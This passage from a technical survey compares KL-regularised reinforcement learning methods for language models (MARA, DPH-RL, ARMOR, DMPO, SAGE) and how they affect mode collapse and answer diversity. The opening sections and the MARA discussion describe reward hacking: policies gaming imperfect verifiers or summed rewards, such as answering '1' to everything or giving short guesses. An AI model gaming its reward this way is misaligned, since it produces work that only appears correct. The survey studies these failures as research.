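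This happens because the problems share the model's weights, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem raises its probability on all of them, and rejecting it lowers that probability. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered. A gate could therefore tighten the penalty on accepted answers that keep turning up on unrelated problems, such as the "1" that one model learned to give to nearly everything. The gate would have to use final answers or fixed phrases, because good reasoning methods also recur.

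Another source of doubt is a second, imperfect judge, such as an extra set of tests or a model that reads the reasoning. Adding the judge's score to the reward can work badly, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They rewarded Qwen3-4B for correct answers and for short ones. When the two rewards were added together, pass@4 was 22%, because a short guess is much easier to produce than a correct solution. When brevity counted only if the answer was correct, pass@4 was 58%, and answers were still 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone. Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder case on grade-school maths, where a small model trained without regularisation concentrated on the formatting reward and lost accuracy.

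In a similar comparison for images, He and colleagues added Aesthetic and ImageReward to the training reward with a weight of 0.1 each, and the policy learned to render text much more slowly than with GARDO. Using the judge only as a gate also limits what the policy can gain by fooling it. If training makes a one-in-1,000 answer nearly certain, the policy avoids a penalty of 6.9 nats, equivalent to 0.28 in reward at β = 0.04. A judge whose score is part of the reward can increase the reward even when the answer is wrong. The gate still misses any exploit that satisfies both the verifier and the judge, and such exploits can spread freely because they are not penalised.

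The policy's success rate on a problem is a third clue to whether a reward is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 1,000 attempts produce 500 correct answers and 5 false acceptances, so an accepted answer is almost certainly right. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, there will be about 1 correct answer and 10 false acceptances. A gate based on this calculation would put the strongest penalty on accepted answers to the hardest problems, where real discoveries appear. But a person or a slower checker can examine 11 accepted answers individually, and any confirmed discovery then needs no penalty.

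## Changing the divergence or the target distribution

Schedules, token weights and gates change where and how strongly the KL penalty applies. Most still steer the policy towards the same kind of target, the reference distribution reweighted towards high reward. If that target is lopsided, a policy that reaches it will be lopsided too. Some researchers have therefore changed the target, and others have replaced reverse KL with a divergence that penalises the policy more for dropping an answer.

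### When the objective asks for collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that losing diversity is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. They start from the log-odds rule for the optimum.

With learned rewards, lowering β magnifies small differences in score. Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often, and they earn rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as often as the other. Because a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, the target distribution at a low β puts nearly all its probability on whichever answer scores slightly higher, even if the difference is only noise.

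A verifier that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 avoids that problem, but the optimal policy keeps the reference model's imbalance among correct answers. If the reference model uses one correct method of proof 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy uses the two in the same 94% to 6% split at every β.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that a KL penalty rules out mode collapse because the optimum gives every output a probability above zero. The optimum does give every output a probability above zero, but an output with a probability of one in 10⁴³ meets that condition and will never be sampled in practice.

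When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, answers $a$ and $b$ end up equally likely only if

$$r(b)-r(a)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\big]$$

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the rarer answer earned a reward of 1 and the more common one 0.75, and their log-probabilities differed by 1.9. According to the formula, the trained policy should give the two answers equal probability at β = 0.132. As expected, it preferred the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.1. With three or more good answers, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

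They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model preferred. The target distribution keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, which explains the bias towards 1 but not the disappearance of 2. That was probably due to chance. Once one answer gets ahead, equal rewards don't restore the balance, and a penalty this small does very little to correct it.

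### What forward KL changes

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the usual labels, "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL, apply to models too simple to represent the target. If you fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spreads it over both. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence.

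Used as a penalty towards the reference model, forward KL also changes the target. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table returns to the two equally common answers that earn 1 and 0.9, and gives the share of the second-best answer at the optimum.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
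|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.04 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.001 | Practically 0 | 0.5% |

Under forward KL, a near-best answer's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The policy can therefore still sample that answer at a low β, but only once in 200 attempts at β = 0.001. If the two rewards are equal, the denominators are equal too, and the policy keeps the reference model's proportions, just as it does under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore reduces the effect of small reward gaps but does not make a rare method more likely relative to a common one that earns the same reward.

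### MARA and inverse probability scaling

The balance condition suggests a remedy, which GX-Chen and colleagues call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, the program picks the good answer $z$ that the reference model finds most likely, and gives every good answer $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

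Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. In the 15-to-1 example at β = 0.1, the rarer proof gets a reward of 1.27 instead of 1, and the optimal policy gives both proofs the same probability.

After subtracting the KL penalty from this reward, the total for a good answer is $r(z)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\beta\log\pi(y)$. The reference probability of $y$ cancels, so among good answers MARA replaces the reference penalty with a plain entropy bonus. The threshold is then the only safeguard. If an exploit with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model passes the threshold, the optimal policy makes it as common as an ordinary good answer. The bonus also depends on the exact text rather than the idea behind it, so odd wording is rewarded just as an unusual method is.

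In the task with two permitted answers, the model learned in many MARA runs to give 1 and 2 almost equally often without becoming less correct. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended prompts, adding MARA to a version of RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The table shows scores from a reward model not used in training, the average number of functionally different answers, and how much the answers varied in meaning.

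| Method | Held-out reward | Different answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward KL version led RLOO by about two standard errors on the first two measures, and the reverse KL version led it by about one or less. Neither version recovered the original model's diversity of meaning. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 13% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method for the same number of reward calculations, but the molecules were not consistently more varied in structure.

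*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more radical change, called inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The program has to treat the scaled reward as a constant during each update, because otherwise the average of $r/\pi$ is the sum of all the rewards, which the policy can't change. The gradient is then that of $\sum_y r(y)\log\pi(y)$, which is highest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would have probabilities of 53% and 47%.

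The KL penalty then moves the policy from reward-proportional sampling towards the reference model, with β controlling how far, and is no longer needed to prevent collapse. The drawback is that dividing rewards by probabilities adds noise, as it does in the natural policy gradient.

### When the model cannot represent the target

A language model may not be able to reproduce its target exactly, in which case the old intuition about reverse KL applies again. With rewards of 1 and 0, the ideal end point is the filtered model, which gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model. Dymetman shows what can happen when the trained model cannot match the filtered model.

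Suppose the reference model produces three correct outputs in the proportions 20 : 44 : 36. One available policy is correct 93% of the time and keeps those proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives 88% of its outputs to one answer. Their divergences from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The second policy earns 0.05 more reward but diverges by 0.78 nats more, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.064. The filtered model would score higher still, but if the network can't represent it, lowering β favours the policy that concentrates on one answer.

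Dymetman argues that this situation is common. A network can repeat one correct answer just by making one token likely at each position, but to keep the right proportions among all correct answers, it has to coordinate its choices across the whole text. Other researchers have proved that some simple verifiers define filtered models that no standard language model can match.

The effect can be calculated exactly in a small example. The outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so its choice of the third token cannot depend directly on the first.

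| β | Most common outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |

The policy solves the task by repeating a token, and then settles on one token to repeat. It stops producing six correct sequences that make up about 49% of the filtered model's output.

The policy that minimises forward KL from the filtered model avoids this collapse, but it is correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the reference model. A model that can't represent the target must lose either accuracy or coverage, depending on the choice of divergence.

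Collapse also occurred when Dymetman gave the policy enough memory to represent the filtered model and started training from the reference model with a small β. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. This supports lowering β gradually, even when the final optimum is the same.

### Rehearsing the reference model's answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, use the penalty to make the policy rehearse what it could already do. Their method, DPH-RL, draws on f-divergences, a family of measures with the form

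$$D_f(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big)$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Both directions of KL belong to it. So does the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

Before training, the reference model answers every prompt eight times. Prompts it answers correctly at least six times (seven for Qwen models) form a "near-perfect" set, and the rest form an exploration set. On the exploration set, the policy trains on the reward with no penalty. On the near-perfect set, it trains on the divergence alone, using stored correct answers from the reference model. With forward KL, this amounts to supervised training on the model's earlier answers.

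Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries from the Bird collection. Spider is a different collection of queries. The last column gives the average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
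| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, reverse KL did as well as forward KL. They differed on tasks outside the training data, where DPH-RL preserved the original model's performance in mathematics and ordinary reverse KL did worse than no penalty. None of the methods in the table kept the original pass@16 on either collection of queries.

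When the models were trained on mathematics instead, the average pass@k of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL and to 70.4% with forward KL. Llama's average fell from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL and to 54.4% with forward KL.

The direction of the divergence explains only part of this. Li and colleagues also tried α-divergences, which lie between the two kinds of KL. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 83.6% as α increased from 0.2 (nearer reverse KL) to 0.8 (nearer forward KL). But even with α at 0.2, the model scored 57.9% on mathematics, nine points higher than with the ordinary reverse KL penalty, so much of the protection seems to come from the stored answers and from splitting the prompts.

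The JS results support the same conclusion. JS divergence is not strongly mass-covering. If a policy drops one of two equally common answers, the JS divergence is only 0.22 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for reverse KL, and its pull on the lost answer fades to zero. A JS penalty can therefore help preserve an answer the policy still gives, but it can do little to restore one the policy has stopped giving.

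DPH-RL shifts the trade-off between pass@16 and single-answer accuracy but does not remove it. When Li and colleagues used every training prompt for both rehearsal and exploration, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

### Anchor samples in the training group

*ARMOR* puts the reference model's answers directly into the reinforcement-learning update. It starts from measurements taken after 100 steps of continued training, in which reverse KL fell sharply as β increased but forward KL fell much more slowly.

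Reverse and forward KL can differ, as the earlier example of a solution that the reference model gives 2% of the time shows. If the policy gives it only once in a million attempts, reverse KL is just 0.02 nats, but forward KL is 0.18 nats. A policy can lose many uncommon solutions in this way while the reverse KL in the training log stays low.

β values up to 0.1 only delayed the fall in validation scores, and a β of 1 prevented it by stopping improvement as well. *ARMOR* therefore drops the penalty. Each group contains the policy's own answers plus one correct answer from the reference model, called an anchor. The update also replaces the usual probability ratio with a ratio of mixtures:

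$$\frac{a\,\pi+(1-a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{a\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+(1-a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $a$ is the policy's share of the mixture. Clipping this ratio allows larger changes to tokens that the reference model considers likely.

The reference is the best checkpoint from an earlier DAPO run, so the anchors preserve that checkpoint's solutions, not those of the original model. Continued training from the checkpoint raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Pass@16 rose by less than two points in both cases, so most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems that the checkpoint could already solve in some attempts.

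Anchors alone stabilised training, while the mixture ratio alone raised accuracy at first, before it collapsed. The algorithm skips any prompt on which all of the policy's own answers fail, so anchors can't help with problems that the policy has stopped solving.

### Matching a target within the group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, a method meant to approximate minimising forward KL from a reward-based target without sampling from that target. Within each GRPO group, DMPO gives answer $i$ a target share proportional to $e^{r_i/\alpha}$, where α is a temperature. It then computes the policy's share from the average log-probability per token and adds the squared difference between the two shares to the loss. DMPO uses squared error instead of forward KL because the gradient of forward KL can explode when the policy's share nears zero.

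The group contains only answers that the policy has just produced. DMPO does not compare answers that the policy no longer produces, so it covers the modes of the group rather than those of the full target.

Averaging per token also weakens the claim that DMPO samples answers in proportion to their exponentiated rewards. Two answers with equal rewards, one of 100 tokens and one of 200, both meet the target if their log-probabilities average −0.3 per token. Their total log-probabilities are −30 and −60, so the policy samples the shorter one about 10¹³ times as often.

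DMPO outperformed GRPO in experiments by Li, Li and colleagues. They trained models on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities, and scored each answer as a percentage of a good reference solution. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on visual ones, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO.

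Those figures measure quality, so they don't show that DMPO produces more diverse outputs. Its entropy was lower than GRPO's during training. A version with JS divergence scored 38.6% on the visual problems, barely better than GRPO, so the gain may come more from the squared-error term than from covering more modes.

### Reshaping the anchor

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, keep reverse KL but change the distribution it pulls towards. They multiply the reference probability by a positive guide function $q$, which makes the optimum

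$$\pi^*(y)\propto q(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Expanding the penalty shows that this is the same as adding $\beta\log q(y)$ to the reward. MARA fits the same form, with $q=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for good answers. MARA selects which answers to promote by their reward, whereas SAGE's guide function does not depend on correctness and instead identifies places where the model is uncertain.

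The best version, called Branch, raises $q$ above 1 at tokens where the policy's entropy exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several penalties and averaged the results over three sets of competition problems and five seeds.

| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 25.8 | 70.1 |
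| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| SAGE, Branch | 28.4 | 72.9 |

Removing the penalty raised the training reward but lowered both test scores. SAGE and forward KL reached nearly the same pass@256, so SAGE's advantage is in pass@1. That advantage is uncertain because the largest part of it came from the AMC problems, where accuracy rose from 43.0% to 46.5%, less than one standard error. On a second model that already wrote long chains of reasoning, SAGE and ordinary GRPO differed by only 0.3 points on both measures.

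A more direct result concerns strategy collapse, in which a policy keeps solving problems but uses fewer methods. Pass@k can't detect this because it doesn't measure how a model reaches an answer. Lee and colleagues searched correct solutions for keywords that signal different kinds of reasoning. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of solutions before training, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after SAGE. Keywords are a crude measure, since a solution can mention contradiction without using it, but the change was in the direction SAGE was designed to produce. Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that a run with reverse KL produced one style of solution, while a run with forward KL produced several.

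### Why the results on forward KL disagree

DPH-RL and SAGE both achieved better pass@k with forward KL. But Yao, Wang and colleagues got far better results on their largest model with FRPO, which follows the reverse KL gradient, than with GRPO's usual k3 loss, which follows the forward KL gradient.

The task can't be the whole explanation, because all three groups tested on mathematics. The model matters more. On Yao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, k3 did better than FRPO on both AIME exams.

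The source of the samples probably matters most. If the reference model gives a solution 2% of the time and the policy gives it once in a million, a k3 loss can raise the solution's probability only when the policy happens to sample it, and then with a weight of about 20,000. Almost every batch will lack the solution and do nothing to restore it. DPH-RL would rehearse it regularly, because it would make up about one in 50 of the stored answers from the reference model. The two methods can therefore have the same average gradient and still behave quite differently over a real training run.

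FRPO also penalises each token for later divergence, so its lead over k3 can't be attributed to the direction of KL alone. If the "reverse KL" baselines in the other two papers used k3 in the loss, as GRPO normally does, they also followed the forward KL gradient, and the papers compared ways of sampling more than kinds of divergence. A clean test would use the same model, prompts and source of samples for both directions, and tune β separately for each.

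### Keeping solutions and finding new ones

A method can raise pass@k by keeping solutions that training would otherwise remove or by finding solutions that the reference model lacks, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

| Method | Keeping existing solutions | Finding missing ones |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | Kept both answers in the two-answer task | More distinct molecules, but no test against the original model's reach |
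| DPH-RL | Kept mathematics after training on queries | Solved some problems that the original failed eight times |
| *ARMOR* | Prevented the decline of a good checkpoint | Pass@16 up by less than two points |
| DMPO | Not measured directly | Better solutions, but no test against repeated sampling |
| SAGE | Kept pass@256 above its starting level | A rare kind of proof became four times as common |

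None of the entries in the last column shows that a model gained a new ability. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, so the original model could probably have solved many of the problems that DPH-RL newly solved if it had been given more attempts. Even 256 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Lee and colleagues say that SAGE only redistributes probability among texts that the reference model can already produce.

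Changing the target doesn't remove the need to sample a solution before rewarding it. MARA, inverse probability scaling and DMPO can promote a rare answer only after the policy has written it, and DPH-RL and *ARMOR* rehearse answers that the reference model has already given. SAGE comes closest to encouraging the policy to find a solution for the first time, because its bonus applies to uncertain steps whether or not the answer is correct, but this includes uncertain steps that don't lead to a solution. A convincing test of whether a method finds new solutions would need problems that the reference model had failed thousands of times, and would need to check the reasoning as well as the final answer.
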